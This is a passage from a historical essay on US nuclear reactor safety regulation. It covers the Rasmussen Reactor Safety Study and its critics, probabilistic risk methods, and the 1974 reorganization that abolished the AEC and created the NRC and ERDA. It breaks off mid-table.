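In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan the work. The AEC wanted an outsider to lead the study because the hearings on emergency cooling were damaging its credibility. Hanauer had long doubted that anyone could list all the ways a reactor might fail or find enough data on how often its parts broke. Rasmussen warned him that the result would be imprecise. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer wondered. He decided they might have to "learn by trying," because a study of damage without probabilities would only be another WASH-740.

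The officials above him were less interested in method. Much of Wellock's account comes from a notebook of their discussions kept by Thomas Murley, an AEC staff member who was helping Rasmussen. In Murley's summary, the general manager, R. E. Hollingsworth, thought the study would "bury WASH-740." James Schlesinger, an economist who had become the AEC's chairman in 1971, told industry leaders that the study would put WASH-740 into perspective for the public. He also expected it to show that reactors were designed far more cautiously than necessary.

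James Ramey was harder to persuade. He remembered the trouble over the 1965 update and did not want Rasmussen to study the consequences of accidents until Rasmussen had convincing estimates of their odds. Nuclear companies asked why anyone should study the consequences if the odds turned out to be low. The commissioners at first gave way and limited that part of the work to an "exploration of implications."

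At a meeting in January 1973, Ramey said the study might turn out like a successful operation in which the patient died. Commissioner Dixy Lee Ray, a biologist, pointed out that if Rasmussen left out the consequences, someone else could take them from WASH-740. Ramey joked that he would oppose the study if it showed a single death.

But Ramey also saw how the study could help nuclear power, and he added a section comparing reactors with other dangers. The staff explained the section's purpose by noting that people accept risks every day when they use cars, airplanes, subways and elevators. The section later became the study's executive summary and caused most of the trouble that followed.

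Schlesinger made Levine the study's full-time staff director because Rasmussen worked on it only part-time. Levine had such a temper that some of his staff remained standing in his office so they could dodge whatever he threw. He wanted a tool for regulators. He thought calculating risks could help them settle technical disputes that had dragged on for years, and that learning to do it would make the regulatory staff more capable.

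In August 1972 the AEC's chairman told the Joint Committee that the study would also help the agency recommend to Congress whether to extend or change the Price-Anderson Act, according to a statement that Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress on behalf of the NRC.

### The release in 1973

While Ramey was holding out, Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue for the 1965 update. The AEC's leaders concluded that they had to release it. Wellock does not date the release, but his sequence of events puts it between the end of May and September 1973.

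Nuclear Monitor (2007), an antinuclear newsletter, instead credits the Union of Concerned Scientists, which it says forced publication in 1973 with a Freedom of Information Act request. The two accounts may describe the same pressure, since a lawyer who threatened to sue for government papers in 1973 would probably have relied on the act. But the newsletter cites no document for the request and wrongly says the update was finished in 1965. Wellock is the NRC's historian and worked from the AEC's records, so Cherry's threat is the better supported explanation. The Union did obtain other AEC papers under the act, which may be why it later got credit for this one.

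Cherry's threat also ended the argument over Rasmussen's study. Ramey had been trying to avoid publishing any new figures on consequences, and now the estimate of 45,000 deaths was about to make headlines anyway. At the end of May 1973 Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough forecast of his results. He put the chance of a core melt with serious health effects at about one in a million. The worst case would kill 1,400 people soon after the accident and might happen once in ten billion years. Rasmussen had not yet done much of the detailed analysis, and his forecast relied mainly on estimates of how often a reactor vessel might burst, but it satisfied Ramey. Murley wrote "OK to go ahead!" in the last entry of his notebook. Ramey left the commission a month later.

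The commissioners still had no believable odds to publish alongside the damage estimates, so they promised to provide them later. Rasmussen told a Joint Committee hearing in September that the upper limits in WASH-740 were "far from reality" and that he expected his own report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power, which delighted Craig Hosmer, a congressman on the committee. The AEC also began writing in its environmental statements that the Reactor Safety Study would deal with the probability of Class 9 accidents, the second time in three years that it had answered its critics with a study that did not yet exist.

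Rasmussen had a point about the upper limits, which were deliberately pessimistic. But by predicting a favorable result before he had one, he made it easier for critics to dismiss whatever he found. He also had to contend with sixteen years of publicity for the old figures. Time magazine wrote that WASH-740's example of an accident that killed 3,400 people had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument.

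On November 10, 1974, after the update's release, the *New York Times* reported on AEC files showing that the agency had suppressed information about the effects of reactor accidents. The next day Ruth Caplan, the president of a citizens' group in Oswego, New York, wrote to the AEC's director of regulation. Caplan (1974) concluded from the article that the AEC had withheld the information because publishing it would have hurt plans for plants at Nine Mile Point, eight miles from Oswego, and at Oyster Creek. The records from 1964 and 1965 show that the AEC was concerned about new plants, but also more broadly about public opinion and the Price-Anderson Act.

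Caplan asked the AEC to hold public hearings on the update before it gave the first reactor at Nine Mile Point a permanent operating license or let the utility build another. She also asked it to rescind the provisional license of the neighboring FitzPatrick plant. She admitted that hearings were unusual at that stage, but said that suppressing evidence was unusual too. She was writing in 1974, more than a year after the AEC had released the drafts, and the news had evidently not reached even an active local group whose members lived near three finished or planned reactors. The drafts might have been much more useful to the people of Oswego in 1965, before the plants were built.

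### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's team tried to work out the chance of an accident from the chances that individual parts would fail, something WASH-740 had judged impossible in 1957. The team had more powerful computers than were available then, and more records of how often valves, pumps and switches broke. It also had the fault tree, a method Bell Laboratories had devised in 1962 for the American ballistic missile program. NASA had also tried the method in the 1960s, but began to back away from it, because the numbers were so uncertain, at about the time that nuclear engineers took it up.

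In a simple example with invented numbers, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and either of two emergency pumps can then keep the core covered with water. An event tree follows the accident forward from the broken pipe, splitting at each safety system into one branch where the system works and one where it fails. The branch where both pumps fail leads to a core melt, and it splits again according to whether the containment holds.

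Analysts estimate the probability of a branch by drawing a fault tree for the system concerned. They start with the system's failure and trace it back to the parts that could cause it, noting whether any one part's failure is enough or several must fail together. If each pump fails one time in 100, and both must fail for the core to lose its water, the analysts multiply the two chances and get one in 10,000. Multiplying that by the chance of a broken pipe gives one core melt in 10 million reactor-years.

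But the analysts can multiply the chances only if the pumps fail independently. Bartel gives the case of two pumps that fail because someone has maintained both of them incorrectly, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose this kind of mistake disables both pumps one time in 1,000:

| Event | If the pumps fail only independently | If a shared mistake also disables both one time in 1,000 |
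|---|---|---|
| Pipe breaks | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| Both pumps fail when needed | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 900 |
| Core melts | 1 in 10 million per year | About 1 in 900,000 per year |
| Core melts and the containment fails too (1 time in 10) | 1 in 100 million per year | About 1 in 9 million per year |

The shared mistake is rare, but it makes a core melt eleven times as likely. Adding a third pump would lower the estimated risk a hundredfold if the shared mistake is left out, but would hardly change it if the mistake is included. Clifford Beck had made much the same point to GE.

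GE and the AEC's advisers had already had a similar dispute. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the ACRS, questioned the reliability of the system that stops the chain reaction by inserting the control rods. Most plants need a quick shutdown about once a year because of a problem such as a loss of the water supply to the steam system. Epler estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in 1,000 attempts, so a country with 1,000 reactors could expect roughly one failure a year. He had allowed for common-cause failures, such as those from an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect like the one that had disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

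GE put the odds of such an accident at less than one in 400 trillion. Hanauer called this "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities." Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave estimates between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

The dispute led the regulatory staff to state a numerical goal for the first time, though only informally. The chance of a major accident was to be no more than one in a million per reactor-year, and no single type of accident was to contribute more than a tenth of that. Nobody could check this against experience. Showing that the probability of a given type of accident was below one in 10 million would take about 30 million reactor-years without one, by the reasoning behind Planning Research's 1965 ceiling of one in 500. The staff could rely only on calculated estimates, and GE had just shown how easily these could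 go wrong.

### What Rasmussen and Levine found

The AEC published the draft as WASH-1400 in August 1974. Hendrie's later statement gives the date as April, but the regulatory staff's comments in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's files record that the agency distributed it on August 20. The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 17,000 per reactor-year in the draft and about one in 20,000 in the final version.

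With 1,000 reactors running, a number the team considered for the year 2000, a yearly chance of one in 17,000 per reactor would mean a core melt about every 17 years, compared with every thousand years at one in a million. Rasmussen's forecast of May 1973 is not quite comparable, because it covered only melts that seriously harmed people's health, while the later figure covered all core melts, including those that would do little damage. But Wellock writes that regulators had come to think of one in a million as the chance of any meltdown, and that the result was a revelation even to Rasmussen.

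Rasmussen and Levine found that the complete break of a large pipe, the subject of the emergency cooling hearings, contributed less to the risk than people had thought. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error, common-cause failures and other events that seemed minor when they began. The findings on small mishaps bore out GE's earlier complaint. Rasmussen and Levine also identified a loss of all electrical power as an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

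The commissioners had approved the study because they expected it to confirm what they already believed. It did so in one respect, because the team calculated that most core melts would do much less harm than people feared. The final version, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), explained that a containment would usually hold for some time after the core melted. Meanwhile, water sprays would wash radioactive material out of the air inside, and more would settle on the walls. If the molten fuel then ate through the concrete floor, the soil would trap almost everything except the gases.

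The study found that accidents were more likely than the AEC had assumed but usually milder than its critics had assumed. Robert Budnitz, a physicist who helped review the study in the 1970s, told NRC staff in 2015 that some opponents could not believe it, because they had been assuming that every core melt would contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. That was Brookhaven's worst case from 1965. Budnitz thought the team had missed no important type of accident and that its frequencies were "more or less right." His judgment is informed, though he was also describing the founding work of his own field.

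None of this would have come out if the AEC had kept to Ramey's original terms or settled for another study of worst cases. The officials who wanted publicity supplied the money and staff, and Levine and Rasmussen used both to look for failures that nobody had planned for. The AEC was lucky to have hired them, because it had no rule requiring them to report an unwelcome answer. The way it presented the results to the public shows what answer it had hoped for.

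### The executive summary

Dixy Lee Ray, who was chairman by 1974, gave Congress an early account of the results. She compared the chance of a major accident with that of drawing four of a kind in poker twice. The chance of being dealt four of a kind in five cards is about one in 4,165, so the chance of getting it on two deals in a row is about one in 17 million, although exchanging cards improves the odds. Critics objected to comparing Rasmussen's uncertain estimates with poker odds, which can be calculated exactly.

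The new NRC published the final report in October 1975. About 60 people had worked on the study, which cost about $4 million. The executive summary said a group had done the study under Rasmussen's "independent direction." That phrase was fair to Rasmussen but overstated the study's independence from the AEC. The AEC had called it an in-house study when it wrote to Congress in 1972, most of the work took place at the agency's headquarters, and Levine, an AEC official, ran it from day to day.

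The executive summary followed Ramey's plan of comparing reactors with familiar dangers. It gave an American's yearly chance of dying as one in 4,000 from a car accident, one in 2 million from lightning, and one in 5 billion from an accident at any of 100 nuclear plants. On one chart, the curve for 100 reactors was close to the curve for meteors. It rated other accidents and natural disasters as about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people.

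For nuclear accidents, these charts showed only the deaths that would occur soon afterward. A footnote explained that the team had no comparable figures on long-term illness from other disasters. That was a reasonable reason to leave such illness off a chart, but radiation can cause cancers many years later, and they might far outnumber the early deaths. The body of the report covered these cancers in detail, while the summary noted only that even a large accident would add too few to stand out from the usual number. The summary also gave the uncertainty in the probabilities as a factor of five in either direction, which was remarkably narrow for a method that analysts had never used on a whole reactor. To its credit, the team left the question of whether the risk was acceptable to "a broader segment of society."

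The NRC then went further than the final report itself, calling it in a press release "a soundly based and impressive work" that provided an "objective and meaningful estimate" of the risk. The new agency had no duty to promote nuclear power, but it had inherited the study and many of the people who had worked on it from the AEC, and it apparently shared some of the AEC's eagerness to reassure.

### The Lewis review

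Morris Udall, an Arizona congressman whose committee oversaw the NRC, held hearings on WASH-1400 and objected that people were using it to help pass an extension of the Price-Anderson Act. In 1977 he told the NRC's chairman, Marcus Rowden, that many people believed the agency had given a misleading impression of how certain and complete its conclusions were, and he asked for an independent group to write a new summary. Rowden instead offered a technical review, which went further than Udall's request because it would also examine the calculations.

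Harold Lewis, the physicist who had led the 1975 study of water-cooled reactors, chaired the review. The other six members came from universities, a government laboratory, the Environmental Protection Agency and the utilities' research institute. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called WASH-1400 a conscientious and honest effort. They considered its combination of event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use the method more widely. They also thought WASH-1400 gave the most complete picture of accident probabilities available.

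The reviewers had much less confidence in the study's numbers. They could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the uncertainty was greater than the team had admitted. The team often had too little data, had sometimes used the wrong statistical methods, and had dealt inadequately with common-cause failures. On the other hand, it had given operators no credit for improvising, as they did when a fire disabled several safety systems at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the team had concluded.

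One reviewer, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever provide much confidence that the chance of a core melt was far below the limit set by operating experience. The types of reactor in the study had run commercially for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the usual statistical rule, this showed only that the chance was probably below one in 67 per reactor-year. The study's much lower estimate of one in 17,000 depended on the trees.

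Lewis and his colleagues were hardest on the executive summary. They wrote that it was "a poor description of the contents of the report" and that people had misused it in arguments about reactors. It understated the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty of the odds, and it was by far the most widely read part. Lewis told the NRC that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks. Ramey had wanted a statement very much like that. Lewis said the agency should not have attached the summary to the report.

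The review group also found that WASH-1400 ignored or evaded some good criticisms of its draft, even though the NRC had announced that more than 1,800 pages of comments had been carefully considered. The report was so hard to follow that outside experts struggled to check it. It was public, as the 1965 update had not been, but few readers could have found its mistakes.

### The NRC withdraws its support

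On January 18, 1979, the NRC accepted the review group's findings. Hendrie, the agency's chairman, sent its statement to three congressional committees. The NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the outside review process had been inadequate. It also said it did "not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident.

The withdrawal was only partial. The commissioners supported wider use of the method in regulation where there was enough data, and they told the staff to keep using it to compare designs or types of accidents. The staff could no longer base decisions mainly on the study's probabilities, and it had to check whether earlier licensing decisions had relied on them. Newspaper headlines mentioned the withdrawal but not the support, so the public probably thought the NRC had rejected more than it had.

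The NRC also ordered its staff to send the Lewis review and the statement to everyone known to have received WASH-1400, and to enclose both with any future copies. The AEC had never attached such a warning to its own reassurances. The NRC's catalogue entry for one reply to a Freedom of Information request lists both enclosures, along with WASH-1400 and WASH-740 (NRC, 2024).

A few days after the statement, several of the people involved discussed it on public television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that the AEC had badly needed a report showing that reactors were completely safe, "and that's what they got." Neither he nor Udall accused Rasmussen of dishonesty, but Udall thought the AEC had probably commissioned the study hoping for such a result. Wellock's evidence about Hollingsworth and Schlesinger supports both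 men's view of the AEC's motive. But Kendall's description fits the summary much better than the study itself, which predicted a core melt every 17 years among 1,000 reactors.

John Taylor of Westinghouse replied that the industry had never used Rasmussen's odds to relax its designs, and that no member of the public had died in a reactor accident. Lewis said his review meant that "we're not as clear about the safety of nuclear power as we were." He did not think it showed that nuclear power was less safe than people had supposed. He also wanted a separate body to investigate minor incidents at reactors, as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, so that the NRC would not be reviewing itself.

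Lewis's group had also made a criticism that got less attention than the argument over the summary. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks, human errors and routine disturbances as major sources of risk, but the group found that neither the NRC's researchers nor its regulators had given them enough priority. Levine, who became head of the NRC's research office, had tried to use the study to find gaps in the rules, but for three years the agency had made more use of the study's reassuring comparisons than of its warnings. Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a small leak and a series of operator errors melted part of the core at Three Mile Island.

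## The break-up of the commission, 1971–1975

When Norman Rasmussen began his study in 1972, the AEC still had the two duties Congress had given it in 1954, to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. Less than three years later it was abolished, partly because of fear of reactor accidents. From 1969 the AEC also had to defend itself over the small amounts of radiation that plants release in normal operation, the warm water they discharge, and its obligations under environmental law, and it lost public trust in each dispute. Then the Arab oil embargo of 1973 gave Congress and the White House an urgent reason to reorganize energy research, and most of the laboratories they wanted to use belonged to the AEC.

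### The dispute over radiation limits

The AEC limited the radiation dose a person could receive from a plant to 0.5 rem a year. It assumed the person stood outdoors at the plant's boundary day and night, all year. According to the NRC's short history of nuclear regulation, most plants in 1968 released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity allowed in liquids and less than 1 percent of that allowed in gases. In May 1969 Minnesota ordered a plant under construction to keep its releases to about 3 percent of the federal limit.

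That year the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed in *Esquire* magazine that fallout from weapons tests had killed 375,000 American infants. He assumed infant mortality should have kept falling after 1950 as fast as it had since 1935, and blamed fallout for the difference. Two British scientists replied that projecting the same trend backward would mean that, less than a century earlier, every infant in the United States had died.

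Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist at the AEC-funded Livermore laboratory in California, also rejected the claim, but he estimated that fallout might have caused as many as 4,000 infant deaths and 8,000 fetal deaths. John Totter, the head of the AEC's biology division, welcomed the critique and asked Tamplin to publish the estimate separately in a technical journal. Tamplin refused to separate them, and the AEC did not try to stop him.

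Tamplin and his superior at Livermore, John Gofman, then turned to nuclear power. Gofman was a chemist and physician who had studied under Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman. In the fall of 1969 they estimated that if every American received the 0.17 rads a year that federal guidelines allowed for the population, there would be 17,000 additional cancers a year. They later raised the estimate to 32,000. They asked the government to lower the limit at least tenfold, and later to lower it to zero.

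Gofman and Tamplin started from the known effects of high doses and assumed that the risk was proportional to the dose. If about 200 million people each received 0.17 rads, the total would be 34 million rads, so their estimate of 17,000 cancers amounts to one for every 2,000 rads, however many people share them. On the same assumption, a hundredth of the dose would cause 170 cancers.

The AEC's scientists answered that a dose spread over years probably did less harm than the same dose received at once. They also saw no way for the whole country to receive the dose allowed at the fence of a power plant. Commissioner Theos Thompson estimated that all the plants then running, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra case of cancer or leukemia a year.

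Much of the disagreement arose because Gofman and Tamplin had calculated how much harm the limit would permit, while Thompson had estimated how much harm the plants would do. Most radiation experts sided with the AEC. But if plants could easily stay far below the limit, it was hard to see why it should remain so high.

The AEC's own regulatory staff had already reached that conclusion. The staff proposed a more than tenfold reduction, and the commissioners approved it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy blocked the change in early 1970, so in March the AEC proposed only that plants keep their releases "as low as practicable." Walker notes that the AEC scientists who attacked Gofman and Tamplin seemed unaware that their colleagues wanted a larger cut than the two critics did.

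In June 1971 the AEC proposed design objectives that would effectively cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100, ten times the reduction Gofman and Tamplin had first requested. The agency got little credit because many critics doubted it would enforce the objectives.

The treatment of Gofman and Tamplin at Livermore, one of the AEC's laboratories, also hurt the agency. The commissioners had considered making laboratory employees clear their public statements with the AEC, but Seaborg argued strongly against it and they decided to let other scientists answer the criticism. Roger Batzel, an associate director at Livermore, nevertheless pressed Tamplin to change a paper that called for a moratorium on new plants. Gofman and Tamplin later claimed that Batzel had left little but "the prepositions and conjunctions." Walker finds this exaggerated, since Tamplin still delivered a forceful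 paper, but calls the censorship indefensible.

In March 1970 Gofman told an audience that no AEC official had "a shred of honesty," which did not help the debate. But he and Tamplin were more believable because they were well-qualified scientists criticizing the agency that paid for their work, and Batzel's editing gave them a real grievance.

They also found an audience in Congress outside the Joint Committee. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine invited them to testify to his subcommittee on air and water pollution and thanked them warmly. When they met the Joint Committee on the same trip, Chet Holifield asked why they had not taken their views to other experts before speaking in public. The AEC's critics had previously had no alternative to the Joint Committee, but they could now take concerns about pollution to Muskie's subcommittee.

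### Warm water and the Calvert Cliffs ruling

Power plants use river or lake water to condense steam and then return it, usually 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer. Nuclear plants added more heat to the water than coal plants did because they used steam less efficiently. The heat could harm fish, and in the late 1960s environmentalists and several members of Congress wanted the AEC to regulate it.

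The AEC maintained that the 1954 act let it regulate only radiation, not waste heat, and federal courts agreed. But it also opposed bills that would have given it authority over waste heat unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same conditions, because it feared that the cost of cooling towers would put nuclear power at a disadvantage. Congress could reasonably consider equal treatment of competing fuels, but a regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power would have had much less reason to insist on it.

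The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, removed the legal objection because the act was not limited to radiation. In December 1970 the AEC proposed a rule to comply with it. Under the rule, the AEC would rely on other agencies' environmental assessments instead of making its own. Its licensing boards would consider environmental questions only if someone raised them at a hearing, and not until March 1971.

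The agency had practical reasons for this. Reactor applications had "all but overwhelmed" its regulatory staff, and it expected long environmental reviews to delay plants that the country needed. It also believed, often correctly, that a nuclear plant was better for the environment than a coal plant, but that belief did not exempt it from the law.

Environmental groups sued over Calvert Cliffs, a plant under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. On July 23, 1971, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the law "makes a mockery of the Act." The ruling required the agency to examine the environmental effects of plants itself, including plants nearly ready to run.

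### Schlesinger's attempt at reform

Seaborg resigned that month after ten years as chairman. His successor, James Schlesinger, came from the White House budget office and wanted to repair the AEC's reputation. He and another new commissioner, William Doub, persuaded their colleagues not to appeal the Calvert Cliffs ruling, and utilities protested that their plants would stand idle.

On October 20, 1971, Schlesinger told industry groups at Bal Harbour, Florida, that the AEC had been right to promote and protect the industry in its early years, but that the industry was now approaching maturity. He said companies should not expect the agency "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles," and that its main role was to be "a referee serving the public interest."

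No chairman had said this before, and many environmentalists were pleased. But Schlesinger could not repeal the 1954 act, and some of the AEC's staff were still designing breeder reactors while others prepared to license them. Schlesinger also hoped that Rasmussen's study would reassure the public, so he was hardly a neutral referee himself.

Old disputes also kept hurting the agency. The hearings on emergency cooling produced bad headlines for a year and a half. In 1970 the AEC had announced plans to store radioactive waste permanently in an abandoned salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, without first studying the geology and groundwater thoroughly. The state geologist and other scientists challenged the site, and by 1972 they were clearly right.

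By then critics regularly cited the AEC's combined duties as an argument against nuclear power itself. One compared the arrangement to "letting the fox guard the henhouse." Walker and his fellow historian Thomas Wellock point out in the NRC's history that the agency's poor reputation was partly unfair, because it obscured the safety requirements that the regulatory staff had imposed against the industry's wishes. Combining the two duties also made it hard for the public to tell whether the agency's reassurances came from its regulators or its promoters.

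### From a department of natural resources to two agencies

Nixon's first plan to reorganize the government's energy work would not have separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. In January 1971 he proposed to merge seven departments into four, one of which would be a Department of Natural Resources. In a detailed message to Congress in March, he complained that the government had scattered its energy programs among many offices, each concerned with one fuel.

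The Senate Committee on Government Operations, in its report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), traced how the plan changed:

| Date | Proposal | Effect on the AEC |
|---|---|---|
| March 1971 | A Department of Natural Resources | The department would set policy and funding for the AEC's research and development. The AEC would otherwise stay as it was |
| June 1973 | A Department of Energy and Natural Resources, an Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) and a Nuclear Energy Commission | ERDA would take the AEC's research, development and weapons work. The new commission would keep licensing and regulation |
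| November 1973 | ERDA and the Nuclear Energy Commission, without the department | The same as in June |
| June 1974 | The Senate committee's version, with ERDA and a Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission | The bill would abolish the AEC and reorganize its regulatory staff |
| October 1974 | The Energy Reorganization Act, with ERDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | The act abolished the AEC |

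Congress did not act on the 1971 plan. By June 1973 Nixon was proposing to spend $10 billion on energy research over five years and wanted one agency to manage it. The AEC was the obvious agency to build on because it had the laboratories and scientists. But it made little sense for an agency that would develop every kind of energy to keep licensing nuclear plants.

The oil embargo that began in October 1973 made the reorganization urgent. In a televised speech on November 7, Nixon asked Congress to consider ERDA and the new commission separately from the proposed department, which was controversial and might have delayed them for years. He also hoped an agency devoted to regulation would license plants faster.

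Holifield sponsored the House bill. He had called for separate agencies in 1956, during the dispute over the Lagoona Beach reactor, and by 1973 he chaired the House Government Operations Committee and was a senior member of the Joint Committee. In the Senate, the bill went to Abraham Ribicoff's subcommittee of the Government Operations Committee rather than to the Joint Committee, which had handled atomic energy bills since 1946. Muskie, a member of the full Government Operations Committee, voted for the bill there.

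According to a book quoted by Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, Congress deserves more credit for the reorganization than the White House. In the book's account, reformers first had to "disarm" the Joint Committee, which had resisted changes that might slow nuclear development. In the Senate committee's chronology, the president took the initiative in 1971 and again in 1973. But the White House needed a Congress willing to consider its proposals for a new agency, and the Joint Committee no longer had the power to keep everyone else from taking up the subject.

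### Conflict of interest or energy crisis?

In the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a file of papers prepared for President Ford before he signed the bill, the budget office listed three major purposes. The first was to bring energy research together in one agency. The second was to separate nuclear promotion from safety regulation, "a reform long sought by many groups," and the third was to create a council to coordinate energy policy. A draft of Ford's signing statement listed eight missions for ERDA and had two paragraphs on the NRC.

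In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an army engineer who worked at the AEC at the time recalled a similar mixture of motives, including broadening the agency's research to other kinds of energy and separating regulation from development. Even years later, he was not sure he fully understood the story.

The embargo probably explains why the split came in 1974. People had objected to the AEC's combined duties since 1956 without persuading Congress to act, and the White House's 1971 plan for a large reorganization of energy policy left the conflict of interest in place. But the energy crisis does not fully explain what Congress did. If Congress had wanted only a research agency, it could have moved the AEC's laboratories there and left the regulators much as they were. The administration's bill came close to doing that, and the Senate committee rejected it.

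### What the Senate committee changed

The administration's bill would have separated promotion from regulation by moving all development work to ERDA. But the committee found that the bill "would have simply renamed the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission" and kept the regulatory division as it was. The sitting AEC commissioners would have moved to the new body without new Senate confirmation, and their staff would still have reported to them through a single director of regulation.

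More seriously, although the administration's bill would have put the regulators and the reactor developers in separate agencies, the new commission would still have had to rely on ERDA's employees or outside contractors for its safety research. The committee considered this "largely similar to the present practice." Milton Shaw's reactor developers had ignored some of the regulators' requests for experiments and put off others for years.

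The committee heard both sides of the old arguments on December 10, 1973, when Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists and James Ramey both testified. Environmental groups generally supported the bill but feared that ERDA would favor nuclear power and that the regulator would be too weak. The committee called Dixy Lee Ray back in March 1974 to answer these concerns, and then rewrote much of the bill.

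Its version gave the regulator a research office with its own staff and guaranteed that staff access to ERDA's information and facilities. The budget office was expected to transfer most of the 54 people who managed the AEC's reactor safety research to the new office. Employees of nuclear companies would have to report dangerous defects or face penalties. The regulator would have to report abnormal events to Congress and the public, and give citizens who challenged a license the technical studies they needed.

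The committee also replaced the director of regulation with three directors of equal rank, for reactor safety, research, and the protection of nuclear materials from theft and sabotage. It explained that the AEC's commissioners had needed a single director because they had to spend so much time on development, and that commissioners whose only duty was regulation could supervise the regulators directly.

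The third directorship was a response to an internal AEC study that had found the protection of bomb materials in private hands "entirely inadequate," partly because the regulatory division gave more attention to reactor safety. Safety and security could thus compete for attention even among regulatory staff, who had no duty to promote nuclear power. The AEC conceded that skilled terrorists might make a bomb from 44 pounds of plutonium, and by 2000 the country's reactors might produce 600,000 pounds a year.

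These changes addressed one of the main objections from 1954, when members of the Joint Committee feared that a separate regulator would lose touch with research. The new regulator would have its own researchers and the right to use the developers' laboratories. The committee estimated that the whole reorganization would add only about $4 million a year to the government's costs, mostly to improve the regulator's technical work.

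### Money and staff

The committee described the AEC's regulatory division as "weak and undernourished" and published these budget figures:

| Fiscal year | Civilian reactor development and regulation combined | Regulation alone | Regulation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | $239 million | $9 million | 3.8% |
| 1970 | $229 million | $12 million | 5.2% |
| 1971 | $232 million | $16 million | 6.9% |
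| 1972 | $287 million | $27 million | 9.4% |
| 1973 | $335 million | $45 million | 13.4% |
| 1974 | $386 million | $54 million | 14.0% |
| 1975 (proposed) | $506 million | $68 million | 13.4% |

Spending on regulation was still small in 1974, but it had grown sixfold in five years, while spending on development had grown by less than half. Regulatory spending per plant rose from about $87,000 to about $219,000, even as the number of plants running, under construction, under review or planned rose from 104 to 247. The regulatory staff grew from 540 people in 1971 to 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 in 1974. The environmental reviews required by the Calvert Cliffs ruling probably account for part of this growth.

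The AEC had begun to strengthen its regulators before the split, which somewhat weakens the case that only a split could have given them enough money. But regulation's share of spending leveled off after 1973, and even a larger staff could not order the experiments it wanted. The regulatory division had one laboratory, worth $1.7 million, while the AEC as a whole owned technical facilities worth $9.7 billion.

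The committee also considered how much the industry might grow, and Congress designed the regulator for the growth that the AEC forecast. The AEC expected the number of reactors in the country to rise from 43 to 1,000 by 2000, and their share of its electricity from 6 to 60 percent. Utilities soon canceled many of their orders, however, and in 2000 the United States had only about a hundred reactors.

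### What the law provided

The House and Senate settled their differences in early October 1974, and Holifield filed the agreed text as *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1974). The House approved it 372 to 1 the next day, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Ford signed it on October 11.

The law declared it "in the public interest" to separate the AEC's licensing and regulatory work from its other functions, and to give each side adequate technical resources. It kept much of what the Senate committee had added but weakened some of it:

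| Subject | Administration's bill | Senate committee's bill | Energy Reorganization Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | AEC commissioners would move over without new confirmation | The Senate would confirm every member, with a balance between parties | The Senate confirms all five members, and no more than three can belong to one party |
| Management | One director of regulation | Three equal directors reporting to the commissioners | Three office directors and an executive director, who cannot stop them from going to the commissioners |
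| Safety research | ERDA's staff or contractors would do it | A research office with its own staff and access to ERDA's facilities | A research office that can do or commission studies. ERDA must cooperate and supply research and information |
| Defects | No provision | Company officers and employees would have to report them, with civil and criminal penalties | Directors and responsible officers must report them, with civil penalties only |
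| Abnormal events | No provision | Reports to Congress every quarter and to the public within 5 days | Reports to Congress every quarter and to the public within 15 days |
| Studies for citizens who challenge licenses | No provision | The commission would have to supply existing reports and respond to requests for new ones | No such duty |

The loss of the last provision mattered to groups like the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had entered the cooling hearings with very few resources. An opponent of a license would still have to find technical evidence largely without help. But the duty to report defects was a substantial gain, because finding a faulty part no longer depended on chance or an inspector. The research office was probably the most important change, since the regulators could now decide for themselves which questions to investigate.

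In 2014 the NRC's historian wrote that both the industry and antinuclear activists had welcomed the new agency. The industry hoped it would make licensing quicker, while the activists hoped it would make licensing stricter.

### Who went where

The AEC closed on January 19, 1975, and Ray moved to the State Department. About 1,900 positions went to the NRC, along with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and the boards that heard licensing cases. The NRC's first chairman, William Anders, was a former astronaut who had been an AEC commissioner. Most of his staff came directly from the AEC's regulatory side, and they brought their rules, their unfinished license reviews and Rasmussen's study with them.

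ERDA was much larger. Its first administrator was Robert Seamans, an engineer who had been secretary of the Air Force. The Senate committee's figures show where it got its resources:

| Source | Budget, fiscal year 1975 | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|
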